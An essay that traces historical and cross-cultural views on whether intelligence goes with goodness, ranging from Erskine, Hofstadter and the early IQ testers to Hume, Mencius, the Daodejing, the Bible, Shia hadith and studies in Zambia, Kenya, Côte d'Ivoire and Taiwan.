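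Erskine traced the English distrust of intellect back to the German tribes described by the Roman historian Tacitus, who valued willpower and despised cunning. Rousseau, who wasn't English, also admired the tribes Tacitus described. But he objected more to learning, and the luxury that came with it, than to natural intelligence. He made an exception for Bacon, Descartes and Newton, whom he called teachers of the human race, and wanted kings to take such men as advisers. His argument from history is weak because Rome became richer, larger and less equal as it became more learned, and any of these changes could have damaged its morals.

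So distrust of the clever is not uniquely English. Erskine's claim may still be true in a weaker form, that the English have distrusted intelligence more than other nations have, but examples chosen from plays and novels can't establish that.

### The American case

Erskine expected the distrust to fade in the United States because he thought immigrants from other countries were bringing "a Greek love of knowledge" that would crowd out the old English prejudice. Half a century later, the historian Richard Hofstadter's *Anti-intellectualism in American Life* (1963) suggested that Erskine had been too hopeful. Hofstadter wrote it after the 1952 election, in which opponents of the thoughtful candidate Adlai Stevenson mocked him and his supporters as "eggheads", and he found similar attitudes throughout the country's history. American use of the phrase "too clever by half" also roughly doubled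 between 1950 and 2011, when it was about equal to British use, according to Not One-Off Britishisms' *Too clever by half* (2011).

Hofstadter distinguished intelligence from intellect. Intelligence is the practical ability to solve problems within fairly narrow limits, and Americans admire it in engineers and businessmen. Intellect is the critical and contemplative side of the mind, which questions the limits themselves. Americans often resent it, partly because they suspect that it is mere cleverness and easily becomes sly or diabolical. They also think of it as cold, impractical and undemocratic. Hofstadter thought much of this resentment came from things people had good reason to value, such as a religion open to the uneducated and a belief in equality, rather than from malice.

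The American case is therefore mixed. A supporter of Andrew Jackson in the 1820s who preferred a man who could fight to John Quincy Adams, who could write, was choosing toughness over learning, but he need not have thought Adams dishonest. Hofstadter gives good evidence that a society can distrust intellectuals while admiring intelligence, but much of it concerns class, religion and party rather than whether clever people are less good.

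### Why the suspicion might be reasonable

There are better reasons to distrust clever people than envy or wounded pride, though these have sometimes been the motive. One is that clever people have more ways to deceive. By itself, this shows only that cleverness makes bad people more dangerous, as Plato and Kant both thought, and cleverness also makes good people more useful. But greater ability also brings greater temptation. Medea tells her husband that an unjust man who speaks well will dare to do anything, because he is sure he can make it sound right. A slow accountant may stay honest partly because he knows he would bungle a fraud. A clever colleague who can see that she would probably get away with it needs a stronger character than his to behave equally well.

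Cleverness also helps people make excuses for themselves, as Antony pointed out. Unlike a dull thief, who knows he is stealing, a clever one can tell herself that the bank is insured, that the loss will reverse by spring, and that the rules about subsidiaries are vague. If she convinces herself, she will feel no guilt and may steal again. This is the most direct argument that cleverness makes people worse and not just more dangerous. It isn't decisive, because the same ability could help her see through an excuse. Experiments could test whether clever people excuse themselves more than others do.

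Another reason is that clever people are hard to check. Suppose half the cars on a lot are sound. An ordinary salesman can make a convincing case for 80 per cent of the sound cars but only 20 per cent of the bad ones. If he convinces you, there is an 80 per cent chance that the car is sound. A brilliant salesman can make a convincing case for 95 per cent of the sound cars and 90 per cent of the bad ones. If he convinces you, the chance that the car is sound is only about 51 per cent, so you have learned almost nothing. You would be right to discount what he says, even if you can't find a flaw in it. People may sense this when they say that someone is too clever to trust.

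The calculation assumes that the salesman will argue for bad cars. If he is honest, his brilliance makes his advice more valuable, because he will spot the faulty gearbox that an ordinary salesman would miss. So the argument gives us a reason to find out about a clever person's character before relying on them, but no reason to think it is bad. It also explains why honest clever people get accused of dishonesty. In 1864 Kingsley wrote that Newman had recommended cunning to the saints and did not think that priests needed to value truth for its own sake. Kingsley could not support this when Newman challenged him. Erskine remarks that Newman was "intelligent as well as good".

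### The harm that fools do

Anyone who prefers a good fool to a clever rogue should also count the damage that fools do. Erskine says that if he gave you poison, meaning to give you wholesome food, he would have to feel some responsibility for "that trifling neglect to find out". He thinks the English praise courage so warmly that they forget to ask why anyone needed it. They remember how bravely people died on a liner that "we drove" through a field of icebergs after full warning, but forget that somebody should have slowed down. He says the same of the warship *Royal George*, which sank with about 800 men when the crew tilted it to work on the hull.

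These examples show that courage is not enough, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence. The captain of a liner is unlikely to be stupid, and he may have gone too fast out of habit or overconfidence. A court martial blamed the loss of the *Royal George* on rotten timbers. Erskine tends to count any failure to think as a lack of intelligence, but clever people can also fail to think.

Thucydides says that in the civil war at Corcyra, the survivors were mostly people of weaker intellect. They feared that their cleverer opponents would outmanoeuvre them in debate and in plotting, so they struck first and without hesitation. The cleverer men were sure that they would see trouble coming, took no precautions and died. Being less clever did not make the survivors harmless, since they killed out of fear of their opponents' cleverness.

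The debate about Mytilene also counts against Cleon's advice to distrust clever speakers. Diodotus, who is otherwise almost unknown, answered that haste and anger do the most harm to good judgement. He argued that killing everyone would only lead the next rebel city to hold out to the end, since surrender would gain it nothing. The Athenians changed their minds by a narrow margin. They had already sent a ship with orders for the massacre, but the crew of a second ship rowed without stopping, even to eat, and arrived just in time to prevent it.

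## Whether the link or the separation is the recent idea

Erskine thought that setting goodness against cleverness was an English habit. Two larger historical claims seem to contradict each other. Some historians think that people began to treat intelligence as the mark of a better sort of person only in the last few centuries, and mainly in Europe and North America. Some philosophers think that goodness and good thinking went together in the ancient world, and that modern people separated them.

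### The case that the link is recent

This case starts from the word "intelligence". According to Zipory, in *Intelligence*, it had no distinct meaning before the nineteenth century and was roughly a synonym for "intellect", which people thought all humans had and all animals lacked. When the biologist George Romanes wrote *Animal Intelligence* (1882), he needed a word for something that a dog could have more of than a crab, because "reasoning" suggested to him an ability that a creature either has or lacks.

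Other qualities also used to rank above intelligence. Cave argues that Christians long valued piety above mental ability, and thought that kings ruled by divine or inherited right, not because they were clever. In the eighteenth century people still put hard work and thrift first. Well into the nineteenth century, they thought civilisation depended as much on moral virtues as on intellectual ones.

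The historian John Carson traces what changed in *The Measure of Merit* (2006), a study of France and the United States between 1750 and 1940. Chelle's (2009) review of the book explains that both republics had proclaimed equality and then had to justify the inequalities that remained. An ability that scientists could measure seemed to justify them objectively. Scientists first measured skulls. Zipory points out that they thought they already knew which race belonged at the top and which at the bottom, so they could rank everyone by intelligence without understanding what it was.

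In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton looked at about 1,000 eminent British men from 300 families and concluded that they had inherited the abilities that made them eminent. He also invented the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock by controlling who has children. Cave says that Galton thought the poor were poor because they were less intelligent, and that he wanted to discourage them from breeding.

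In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet designed a test to find schoolchildren who needed special teaching. The American psychologist Lewis Terman revised it in 1916 and adopted the intelligence quotient, or IQ, a child's mental age divided by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had an IQ of 80. The US Army tested 1.75 million recruits during the First World War. By 1925 Terman's tests were selling 1.5 million copies a year, according to the historian David Brydan in Sabers en acció's *Psychology, human difference, and the controversial history of intelligence science*.

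Some testers thought that people with low scores were morally dangerous as well as less able. In *The Kallikak Family* (1912), Henry Goddard, who brought Binet's test to the United States and coined the word "moron", traced two branches of a New Jersey family to a soldier in the Revolutionary War. The soldier had a son with a tavern girl whom Goddard called feeble-minded, and later married a respectable Quaker. Goddard counted 480 descendants of the tavern girl, including 33 "sexually immoral" people, 24 alcoholics and only three criminals. He said the Quaker's descendants were nearly all upright citizens, and he blamed the difference on inherited low intelligence. But his assistant had judged the intelligence of people long dead from what others remembered of them, and Goddard could not separate the effects of low intelligence from those of growing up poor.

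Terman generalized the claim in *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1916). He thought every feeble-minded person was at least a potential criminal, because he believed moral judgement depends on intelligence just as business judgement does. "Morality cannot flower and fruit if intelligence remains infantile," he wrote. Terman is a better example than Galton of someone who linked intelligence to goodness, because he was writing about virtue itself and not only about success in life.

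Terman's test may have made the link look closer than it was, since it asked twelve-year-olds to explain words such as "pity", "revenge" and "justice". A child who had thought about right and wrong would do better on those questions and so seem more intelligent. Rising scores are also a problem for his idea that people with low scores can't be moral. Goodey (2011) points out in *A History of Intelligence and “Intellectual Disability”* that scores have risen so much that an average person of a century ago would count as intellectually disabled on a modern test. By Terman's reasoning, most of the adults he met in 1916 should have been incapable of morality. He could reply that better schooling raised scores, not greater intelligence, but then his test did not measure what he thought it did.

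### Honour, grace and wit

Goodey takes the most radical position. He starts from the hypothesis that intelligence is not a natural kind, and that people invented it fairly recently as a way of claiming status. He argues that between the Reformation and about 1700, a European man could claim status through honour (noble birth or courage in battle), grace (having been chosen by God for salvation) or wit (close to what we call intelligence). Each also marked out people to look down on, respectively the common masses, the damned and fools. Over time, he says, wit took over much of the role of the other two. If Goodey is right, admiring people for their brilliance is much like the deference people once showed to lords.

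His best example is Richard Mulcaster, the headmaster of Merchant Taylors' School in London under Elizabeth I. Mulcaster wrote about the "natural ability" of gentlemen's sons and the "natural towardness" of other boys, though he thought both consisted of the same things, such as memory and skill with numbers. He used different terms because "ability" meant both a good mind and the inheritance of land, which he didn't see as two different things. A tradesman's son could therefore be as quick as anyone in the class and still not have "ability".

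Goodey is convincing about Mulcaster, but his larger hypothesis is harder to test. He claims that if we sent people with intellectual disabilities back to ancient Greece, they would not resemble the people whom the Greeks called fools, and nobody can run that experiment. He also accepts that there are always some people who can't grasp certain complicated everyday activities, but says that the activities and their importance change. A shepherd who couldn't learn to read might have seemed competent to his neighbours in 1400. That is a good reason to think the boundary of intellectual disability has moved, but it doesn't show that differences in mental ability are an invention.

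### How virtue dropped out of merit

Early supporters of rule by merit usually mentioned virtue as well as talent. In their letters, Thomas Jefferson and John Adams both accepted that nature makes people unequal. Chelle writes that Adams thought the inequality came from birth and wealth, while Jefferson thought it came from virtue and talent. The French Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen (1789) opened all careers to people according to their "virtues and talents", as the National Association of Scholars notes. Jefferson and the French revolutionaries seem not to have thought that talented people were necessarily virtuous, since they mentioned both qualities.

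Writers of the time had plenty of definitions of virtue but found talent very hard to define. A century later the position had reversed, because psychologists could put a number on talent but not on virtue. The British sociologist Michael Young imagined where this might lead in *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a satire that popularized the word "meritocracy". Young's book defines merit as IQ plus effort, and the people who have it run the country until everyone else revolts in 2034. The Princeton Tory, a student magazine, takes Young's complaint to be that people had defined merit too narrowly. It adds that American universities have also admitted students for athletic, musical and social talents. None of these is a moral virtue either. Effort comes closer, but people can also work hard at fraud.

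Some of Young's rebels want people to value one another for kindness and courage as well as for intelligence. They would hardly need to ask for this if everyone already thought that clever people were kind. So a society can honour intelligence above everything else without believing that it makes people good.

More recent writers have also complained that people admire intelligence too much. According to one reviewer, Sandel asks in *The Tyranny of Merit* why anyone should be rewarded for the luck of being intelligent. Brydan told Moore, in *A History of Intelligence with David Brydan*, that a new obsession with a "cognitive elite" began in the 1990s. As examples of how people in American politics now talk about IQ, he cited Elon Musk's call for "high-IQ revolutionaries" to reform the government and Donald Trump's description of Somalis as "low-IQ people". A remark like Trump's expresses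 contempt for the people themselves, not just a low estimate of their test scores.

In a 2014 newspaper article about artificial intelligence, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave objects that people at most times in the last two thousand years would have considered this obviously false. Even Galton believed that achievement required zeal and hard work as well as intelligence.

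Calling this outlook "Western" is too broad. According to Princeton University Press's description of Carson's *The Measure of Merit*, Americans gradually embraced IQ, while the French, whose country produced the modern test, consistently preferred expert judgement. Ranking people by a single score was therefore more an American habit than a French one. Whether non-Western cultures connected intelligence with goodness is a separate question that needs evidence from China, Africa and elsewhere.

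### The case that the separation is recent

In his *Treatise*, Hume put good sense on the same footing as the moral virtues. *Of some Verbal Disputes*, an appendix to his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), gives a history of how people came to separate them. According to Hume, the ancient moralists "made no material distinction" between different kinds of mental qualities, and called all the good ones virtues. For example, Cicero followed the usual division into four cardinal virtues, only one of which covered our duties to other people. Hume doubts that anyone could have persuaded Cicero to count as virtues only the qualities recommended in *The Whole Duty of Man*, a devotional handbook popular in Hume's day.

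Hume blames theology for the change. Theologians treated morality like the civil law, with God giving out rewards and punishments, so philosophers who thought like them made virtue depend on whether a quality is voluntary. Since nobody chooses how clever to be, intelligence no longer counted as a virtue.

He thinks our feelings have never matched this theory. People are ashamed of their stupid mistakes for years, as they are of their bad behaviour. They are also vainer about their wit or learning than about their honesty. He asks whether anyone has ever called a man very virtuous but "an egregious blockhead", except as a joke.

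This is good evidence that people care about seeming intelligent, but weaker evidence that they regard stupidity as a moral fault. A woman who accidentally calls her boss "Mum" in a meeting may be embarrassed about it for years without thinking she did anything wrong. Hume also says that he would rather have a friendly, humane heart for his own happiness, but would prefer other people to think him a brave genius, so he must see some difference between kindness and genius. He admits that when his contemporaries call a man virtuous, they are thinking mainly of how he treats other people.

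Alasdair MacIntyre makes a similar claim in *After Virtue* (1981), in a passage that Verma Report's *MacIntyre On Character and Intelligence* (2019) reproduces. He says that for Aristotle, character and intelligence can't be separated, and "stupidity of a certain kind precludes goodness". He finds the modern view, that they can be separated, both in Kingsley's advice to the sweet maid, which he calls a banality, and in Kant, whose version he calls profound. Kant thought that applying general rules to particular cases takes a natural gift distinct from a good will, and he called the lack of this gift stupidity, so for him a person can be both good and stupid.

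MacIntyre thinks the separation has had practical effects. He finds it hard to imagine people revering bureaucratic experts in a culture that firmly connected practical intelligence with virtue. Suppose a manager can cut a hospital's costs by 12 per cent but thinks the hospital's purpose is somebody else's concern. Today we might call him excellent at his job, whereas Aristotle would call him clever but not wise.

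### Older separations and older links

Hume's own examples support only part of his argument. He quotes the Roman historian Livy, who says that Hannibal's great virtues, such as boldness, prudence and a genius for command, were balanced by great vices, such as cruelty, treachery and carelessness of his oaths. The Renaissance historian Guicciardini similarly describes Pope Alexander VI as a man of admirable prudence and insatiable greed. Both writers call abilities "virtues", which is Hume's point, but they were also describing able men who were wicked, and neither seems to have found this puzzling. A single word can cover two qualities even if nobody thinks they go together. For example, we use "fitness" for both strength and flexibility, although many strong people aren't flexible.

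The ancients also made some of the distinctions that Hume thinks they ignored. In a passage Hume quotes in a footnote, Cicero says that people enjoy hearing about virtues like mercy and justice because everyone benefits from them, while wisdom and eloquence win just as much admiration but give less pleasure. Aristotle divided the virtues into those of character, which we get by habit, and those of intellect, which we get mainly by teaching. MacIntyre knows this, and claims that Aristotle thought each kind incomplete without the other. This is more careful than Hume's claim and fits what Aristotle wrote about cleverness and practical wisdom.

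Hume's explanation has problems too. He says the ancients paid little attention to whether a quality was voluntary. But Hippias told Socrates that the laws are much harsher on people who do wrong deliberately, and Aristotle begins Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* by saying that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily. Not all theologians separated goodness from good thinking, either. Aquinas held that nobody can be good without prudence. If religion was responsible for the separation, it must have been a particular kind of religion, perhaps the kind found in *The Whole Duty of Man*. Carson's history doesn't help much here because, according to Chelle, it never really looks at the religious roots of ideas about merit.

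The idea that clever people might be bad is also easy to find in ancient writing. Euripides' Creon fears Medea because she is clever, and Plato describes a sharp-sighted rogue. So the separation of intelligence from virtue isn't entirely modern, even if Kant gave it a new philosophical basis.

The link between intelligence and goodness is also older than the testers. Socrates had one version of it, though he meant knowledge of what is good, not a quick mind. The Elizabethan poet Philip Sidney was a Calvinist, and Calvinists believed that the Fall had corrupted human reason along with everything else. Yet Goodey shows that Sidney wrote about an "erected wit", a trained mind that might escape this corruption. Sidney was suggesting, more than three hundred years before Terman, that improving the mind could help to undo the effects of sin, though he seems to have had doubts about the idea and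 applied it only to the gentry.

### Worth and virtue

Cave begins the story of the link with Plato and Aristotle, which suggests that the link is not a recent idea. Plato wanted philosophers to be kings. Aristotle argued that people who lack reason are slaves by nature, and that it is better for them to have a master. Cave thinks this way of thinking then lost ground for some two thousand years, until Europeans revived it because they needed to justify taking other people's land. Quillette's *The Aristocracy of Talent* (2021), a review of Adrian Wooldridge's history of meritocracy, also notes that Wooldridge goes back to Plato's *Republic* instead of treating merit as a recent idea.

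Cave, however, writes about who has a right to rule, not about who is honest or kind. Someone may think that clever people should run the country and earn the highest salaries without thinking them more honest than anyone else. Such a person believes that intelligence is linked to social worth, but not to virtue.

People have often treated intelligence and virtue as if they went together. Cave quotes Plato's description of a ruler who has a good memory, learns quickly, and is noble, gracious and a friend of truth. Plato's sentence goes on to list justice, courage and temperance, so the ruler has to be good as well as intelligent. Aristotle says in the *Politics* that slaves have no power of deliberation and that women have it without authority, and he concludes that each has only as much moral virtue as their work requires. In the nineteenth century the clergyman Frederic Farrar dismissed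 whole peoples for adding nothing to the world's knowledge, arts, sciences, manufactures or morals, as if these were all the same kind of failure. People who have decided that a group deserves a lower place in society have a motive for believing that its members are morally worse.

Even so, distinguishing worth from virtue removes most of the conflict between the two historical claims. Cave and Carson write mainly about measured intelligence and social worth. Nobody could tie worth to IQ scores before IQ tests existed, so that link is recent. Hume and MacIntyre write about good judgement and virtue, which Aristotle tied together and Kant and many people after him did not. Both claims can be true, as long as neither side claims to describe the whole relationship between the mind and goodness.

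The separation of intelligence from virtue may have come first and made a new kind of link between them possible. Brydan told Moore that older words such as "wit" and "talent" often involved ideas about character, temperament or spirituality as well as mental ability, and that the modern idea of intelligence "stripped all that away". This helped psychologists, who could now measure intelligence without finding out whether a person was honest. It also allowed Terman to present the connection between low intelligence and crime as a discovery. He couldn't have done that with Aristotle's practical wisdom, which includes goodness by definition. The dates fit reasonably well, since Kant was writing in the 1780s and Terman in 1916. But this is a reconstruction, and the separation can't have been the only thing the testers needed, since the Greeks could already talk about cleverness without character.

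### Whether a recent origin would count against the link

The idea of a link may be true even if it is recent. Scientists established that bacteria cause disease, for example, at about the time Galton was writing.

A discreditable origin doesn't make a belief false either. If a woman suspects her brother-in-law of stealing a ring because she has never liked him, he may still have taken it. But her suspicion isn't evidence, so the police still have to look for the ring. The same is true of the early testers' claims. Cave describes how Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist, used the army's results in 1923 to rank the "Nordic" race above other Europeans and put black Americans at the bottom. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless. What the testers hoped to find is a good reason not to take their word, but we need better data to find out whether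 they were wrong about intelligence and crime.

Likewise, even if Hume is right that theologians caused the separation of intelligence from virtue by thinking too much about divine punishment, Kant may still be right that a stupid person can be good.

Goodey argues that people pick out a set of mental abilities, call the set "intelligence", and then assume that the set is as real as the abilities in it. The history could matter more if the set were arbitrary, because there would then be little point in asking whether intelligent people are good. The usual reply is that the set is not arbitrary, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman took this pattern as a sign of a single general intelligence behind the different measures. Psychologists still argue about that explanation, but the pattern doesn't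 depend on why anyone first wrote the tests, so it makes sense to ask whether people with higher scores behave any better.

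## Intelligence and goodness in Chinese, biblical, Islamic and African traditions

Finding a link between intelligence and goodness in ancient Chinese philosophy or in a Zambian village would suggest that the idea is not just Western. To check, we need to know which word people used for a good mind, whether it implied a good character, and whether they had another word for the cleverness of a cheat. The answers can be hard to see in English translations, because translators often use two English words for one foreign word.

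### Mencius on wisdom and on forcing things

The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, thought wisdom (*zhi*) was a virtue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* lists it beside co-humanity, rightness and ritual propriety. To explain his view, Mencius asks us to imagine suddenly seeing a small child about to fall into a well, in a famous passage that Eno (2016) translates in *Mencius*. Anyone would feel alarm, and not because they wanted to please the child's parents or win the neighbours' praise. Mencius thought everyone has four moral senses of this kind, including compassion, which is the seed of humanity, and the sense of right and wrong, which is the seed of wisdom. On this view, someone who solved puzzles quickly but couldn't tell right from wrong would never become wise.

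Mencius also thought that it is unwise to be inhumane. An arrow maker is no crueller by nature than a shield maker, he said, but his trade makes him worry that his arrows won't wound anybody. Mencius concluded that people should choose their trades carefully, and that a person who fails to be humane when nothing stands in his way lacks wisdom. This resembles Socrates' view that wrongdoers are ignorant, but Mencius put more emphasis on feeling. He thought that people have to develop their moral senses, and that someone who neglects them will fail even to look after his own parents.

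In Eno's translation, another passage says people dislike intelligence because "it forces its way". Mencius contrasts this with Yu, a legendary ruler who ended a great flood by dredging the existing riverbeds instead of digging new channels. If intelligent people worked as Yu did, he says, nobody would object to them. The bilingual edition *《孟子》(二)中·英对照版* shows that the Chinese word for the disliked quality is also *zhi*. Its English version reads, "What I dislike in your wise men is their boring out their conclusions." The Chinese doesn't specify who dislikes it, so Mencius may be criticizing clever people himself or explaining why others dislike them.

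On either reading, Mencius used the same word for the virtue and for the thing people disliked, and the difference lay in how someone used their mind. A person can be at fault for forcing things without being dishonest, like a well-meaning engineer who straightens a river and floods the farms downstream.

Mencius also discussed a dishonest man. Somebody gave a live fish to Zichan, a statesman known for his wisdom, and Zichan told his steward to put it in the lake. The steward ate it and reported that it had swum away. Zichan was delighted, and the steward went off asking how anyone could call Zichan wise. Mencius took Zichan's side, saying that a good person can be fooled by a plausible story, though not by an absurd one. The steward had outwitted his master, but that did not make him wiser.

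### Why Daoists distrusted wisdom

The *Daodejing*, a collection of short Daoist chapters from about the same period, is much more hostile to *zhi*. Chapter 18 includes the line "When wisdom and intelligence come forth, there is great hypocrisy" (Ivanhoe's translation, in *Laozi*). One reading is that once people admire a quality, others have a reason to fake it. For example, if a governor gives government posts to devoted sons, men who never visited their fathers will make a show of grief at their funerals to get a post.

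Chapter 19 of the *Daodejing* recommends giving up sageliness and wisdom to benefit the people a hundredfold, and giving up cleverness (*qiao*, which also means skill) and profit to put an end to thieves. Chapter 65 says that people are hard to govern when they know too much, and that a ruler who governs through knowledge harms the state. Ivanhoe translates *zhi* as "knowledge" here, so an English reader could easily miss that this is the quality Mencius called a virtue.

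These chapters criticise benevolence and righteousness in the same way as cleverness, so they don't simply contrast bad clever people with good simple ones. According to chapter 18, people start to talk about benevolence and righteousness only after they have abandoned the Way (the natural course of things). Ivanhoe explains that, on this view, people go wrong when they become too reflective and "clever". They then invent artificial ways of living and chase power, honour and wealth. Working out how to look generous would therefore be a similar mistake to working out how to get rich.

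The *Daodejing* does value a kind of understanding, which it calls *ming* ("enlightenment"). In chapter 16, *ming* means knowing what is constant, and it leads a person to work for the good of all. Daoists therefore connected insight with something like goodness, though they denied that *zhi* was the right sort of insight.

The line about hypocrisy may not be original to the book. In 1993 archaeologists found a partial version on bamboo slips in a tomb at Guodian dating from about 300 BC. Its chapter 18 lacks that line, and its chapter 19 rejects wisdom but not benevolence or righteousness. A later editor may have added the attack on Confucian virtues, but the suspicion of wisdom was already in the Guodian version.

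Chapter 65 also deserves some suspicion, because its advice is convenient for rulers. It praises ancient followers of the Way for keeping the people ignorant, and a tax collector can cheat farmers more easily if they can't do the arithmetic. But the chapter forbids the ruler to rely on clever schemes as well.

### The serpent and the book of Proverbs

In Genesis 3:1, the serpent that will talk Eve into eating the forbidden fruit is more *arum* than any other wild animal. One aim of Proverbs, given in 1:4, is to teach *ormah*, a noun from the same root, to the simple, meaning inexperienced people. The King James Version (1611) keeps the connection by using "subtil" for the serpent and "subtilty" for what the simple will learn. The New Revised Standard Version (1989) uses two unrelated words, "crafty" and "shrewdness".

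The Hebrew root shared by *arum* and *ormah* means something close to Aristotle's cleverness, which can serve any end. In Proverbs 22:3 the *arum* person sees danger and hides, while simple people walk on and suffer for it. In Exodus 21:14 a murderer uses *ormah* to kill his neighbour.

The main Hebrew word for wisdom, *hokhmah*, usually has a more virtuous sense. Job 28:28 equates it with fear of the Lord, and understanding with turning away from evil. But *hokhmah* can also mean skill, such as that of the craftsmen who built the tabernacle. Jeremiah 4:22 uses the plural of the ordinary Hebrew word for "wise" to describe people who are "skilled in doing evil" but do not know how to do good.

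A worse example is Jonadab, in the second book of Samuel. He advised the king's son Amnon to pretend to be ill so that his half-sister Tamar would come to his room, where Amnon raped her. The Hebrew text calls Jonadab very wise, but the King James translates the word as "subtil" and the New Revised Standard as "crafty". English speakers rarely call a man like Jonadab wise, so the translators' choice makes sense, but it makes the Hebrew vocabulary look more moral than it was.

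Ben Sira, a Jewish teacher in Jerusalem around 180 BC, wrote that knowledge of wickedness is not wisdom and that some cleverness is detestable. He preferred a God-fearing person with little understanding to a highly intelligent one who breaks the law. Kant held a similar view of the good but dull person about two thousand years later.

The Jewish scholars who translated Genesis into Greek called the serpent the most *phronimos* of the animals, which is Aristotle's adjective for someone with practical wisdom. In the Greek version of Proverbs 1:4, the simple learn *panourgia*, which is Aristotle's word for cleverness with a bad aim. The translators used both words without keeping Aristotle's distinction between them.

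In Matthew 10:16 Jesus sends his followers out like sheep among wolves and tells them to be as shrewd (*phronimos*) as serpents and as innocent as doves. If *phronimos* already implied goodness, as it did for Aristotle, he would hardly have needed to add innocence. Jesus seems to assume that a person can have either quality without the other, and that his followers need both. Without shrewdness, a disciple might tell an informer where the others were hiding, and without innocence he might betray them for money.

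### An intellect and its imitation

A Shia Muslim saying separates the two more sharply than anything in the Bible. It belongs to *al-Kafi*, a collection of sayings of Muhammad and the imams (the leaders whom Shia Muslims regard as his rightful successors). Its tenth-century compiler, al-Kulayni, began the collection with a book on intelligence and ignorance (*Kitab Al-Kafi 1*). Muhammad Sarwar's English translation, *Kitab al Kafi* (2012), opens with a story in which God creates Intelligence and tells it to come forward and then to go back, and it obeys both times.

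In the third saying, someone asks the imam Ja'far al-Sadiq, who died in 765, what intellect (*'aql*) is. He answers that it is what people use to worship God and gain paradise. The questioner then asks about Mu'awiya, who fought Muhammad's son-in-law Ali and became caliph. Mu'awiya was famous for his cunning, so he seems to be a counterexample. Ja'far replies that Mu'awiya had *nakra* (shrewdness) and *shaytana* (devilry), which resemble intellect but are not intellect.

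Ja'far's view is the clearest parallel to Aristotle in these traditions, and it goes further than Aristotle did. Aristotle thought that a wise person and a scoundrel have the same cleverness but use it for different ends. Ja'far says that the scoundrel has only a convincing imitation of what the wise person has.

It is unclear how much of this is philosophy and how much is politics, since Shia Muslims revere Ali and had good reason to deny his enemy a quality they admired. The saying's chain of narrators also includes someone al-Kulayni doesn't name, so Ja'far may never have said it. This hardly matters for the history of the idea, because someone had drawn the distinction by the tenth century at the latest, and al-Kulayni thought it worth preserving.

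Another saying about Mu'awiya is more generous to him. It comes from the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a book of sermons that the scholar al-Sharif al-Radi compiled around the year 1000 and believed were Ali's. In one sermon, Ali says that Mu'awiya is no shrewder than he is, but cheats, and that Ali himself would be among the shrewdest of men if he did not hate treachery. In this saying, cunning is a real ability that a good man refuses to use.

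The word *'aql* does not always imply goodness, either. An editor's note to *Intellect*, on the website hadith.net, explains it as the ability to think, reason and understand, a definition that could fit Mu'awiya. The same page quotes the imam al-Kazim as saying that an intelligent man's sleep is better than an ignorant man's night of prayer. According to *Place of the Intellect in Mulla Sadra's Sharh al-Usul al-Kafi*, the concept of intellect varies among the 34 sayings in al-Kulayni's chapter. Asghari (2017), in *Ontology and Cosmology of the ʿaql in Ṣadrā’s Commentary on Uṣūl al-Kāfī*, adds that the philosopher Mulla Sadra read them somewhat differently from other commentators. So Ja'far was recommending one use of a word that Arabic speakers could also use more neutrally.

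### Asking people what they mean

Scholars and preachers wrote the old texts, and they may not have used words as ordinary people did. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked ordinary people what they mean by words such as "intelligent".

Robert Serpell began studying Chewa children at a village school in Katete district, eastern Zambia, in 1973 and followed a group of more than twenty for as long as they stayed in education, according to *Intelligence and Schooling*, Hunger for Culture's review of his book. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* (Oppong, 2020) gives the sample as 46 children and 61 adults. Serpell described situations to adults, such as a house on fire, and asked them to choose which of several familiar children to send for help and to explain their choice. He learned from their reasons which qualities they valued and what they called them.

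The Chewa word nearest to "intelligence" is *nzelu*. Serpell found that it covered both *chenjela*, which WGBH translates as "cleverness", and *tumikila*, a willingness to take responsibility for a task and cooperate. *Tumikila* includes being attentive, obedient and trustworthy. A boy who could find the quickest way to the next village but stopped to play on the way would have only part of *nzelu*.

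WGBH concludes that people in some African communities "tend to blur" the Western distinction between intelligence and social competence. That seems wrong about the Chewa, since they have a separate word for each. They also seem to recognise that intelligence can occur without social competence, because Chichewa Bibles use a form of *chenjela* to describe the serpent in Genesis. *Nzelu* does not cover everything good about a person either. When the children had grown up, they ranked *ulemu* (respectfulness and compassion) above it.

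In Kenya, Grigorenko and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, studied a village of Luo speakers. They first interviewed 14 children and 13 adults in depth, then held shorter interviews with two more groups of adults, 28 in one and 23 in the other. Four words came up:

| Luo word | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| *rieko* | intelligence, knowledge, skill, competence |
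| *luoro* | respect, care for others, obedience, readiness to share |
| *paro* | thinking a problem through, including how to care for others |
| *winjo* | understanding what people say and what is going on |

Oppong quotes a story from the study that shows how the four fit together. A boy wakes up and realises that his grandmother and the younger children have no food for the coming days, which shows *paro*. He has enough *winjo* to work out what to do, and enough *rieko* to make charcoal and sell it in town at a good profit. He takes all the money home because he has *luoro*, though he would have been just as clever if he had spent it on himself.

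The researchers then asked classmates, teachers and other adults to rate 86 children on the four qualities. The ratings fell into two groups, one for cognitive competence and one for social and emotional competence. Only the ratings for *rieko* were related to the children's scores on Western ability tests and to their marks in English and mathematics. The villagers valued both kinds of competence but could tell them apart, since the ratings should have formed a single group if they had thought that clever children were always considerate.

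In the 1980s, Pierre Dasen and his colleagues asked Baoulé villagers in Côte d'Ivoire what makes a child *n'glouèlê*, the nearest Baoulé word to "intelligent". The villagers mentioned memory, attention and skilful hands, but above all a willingness to help without being told. A girl shows *n'glouèlê* if she sees her mother come back from the fields and starts fetching water before anyone asks. Dasen also gave children tests of logical thinking adapted from the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. The children whom adults rated highly did not generally do better on these tests.

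In Taiwan, Shih-ying Yang and Robert Sternberg (1997) collected descriptions of intelligent people, had others rate them, and found five groups of descriptions that went together. One was general thinking ability, much as in the West. The others were social skills: understanding other people, understanding oneself, knowing when to show one's intelligence and knowing when to hide it. None of these is kindness or honesty, and some are also useful for deceiving people. Intelligence was less closely connected with goodness in these descriptions than in the Baoulé ones, although Mencius had counted *zhi* as a virtue.

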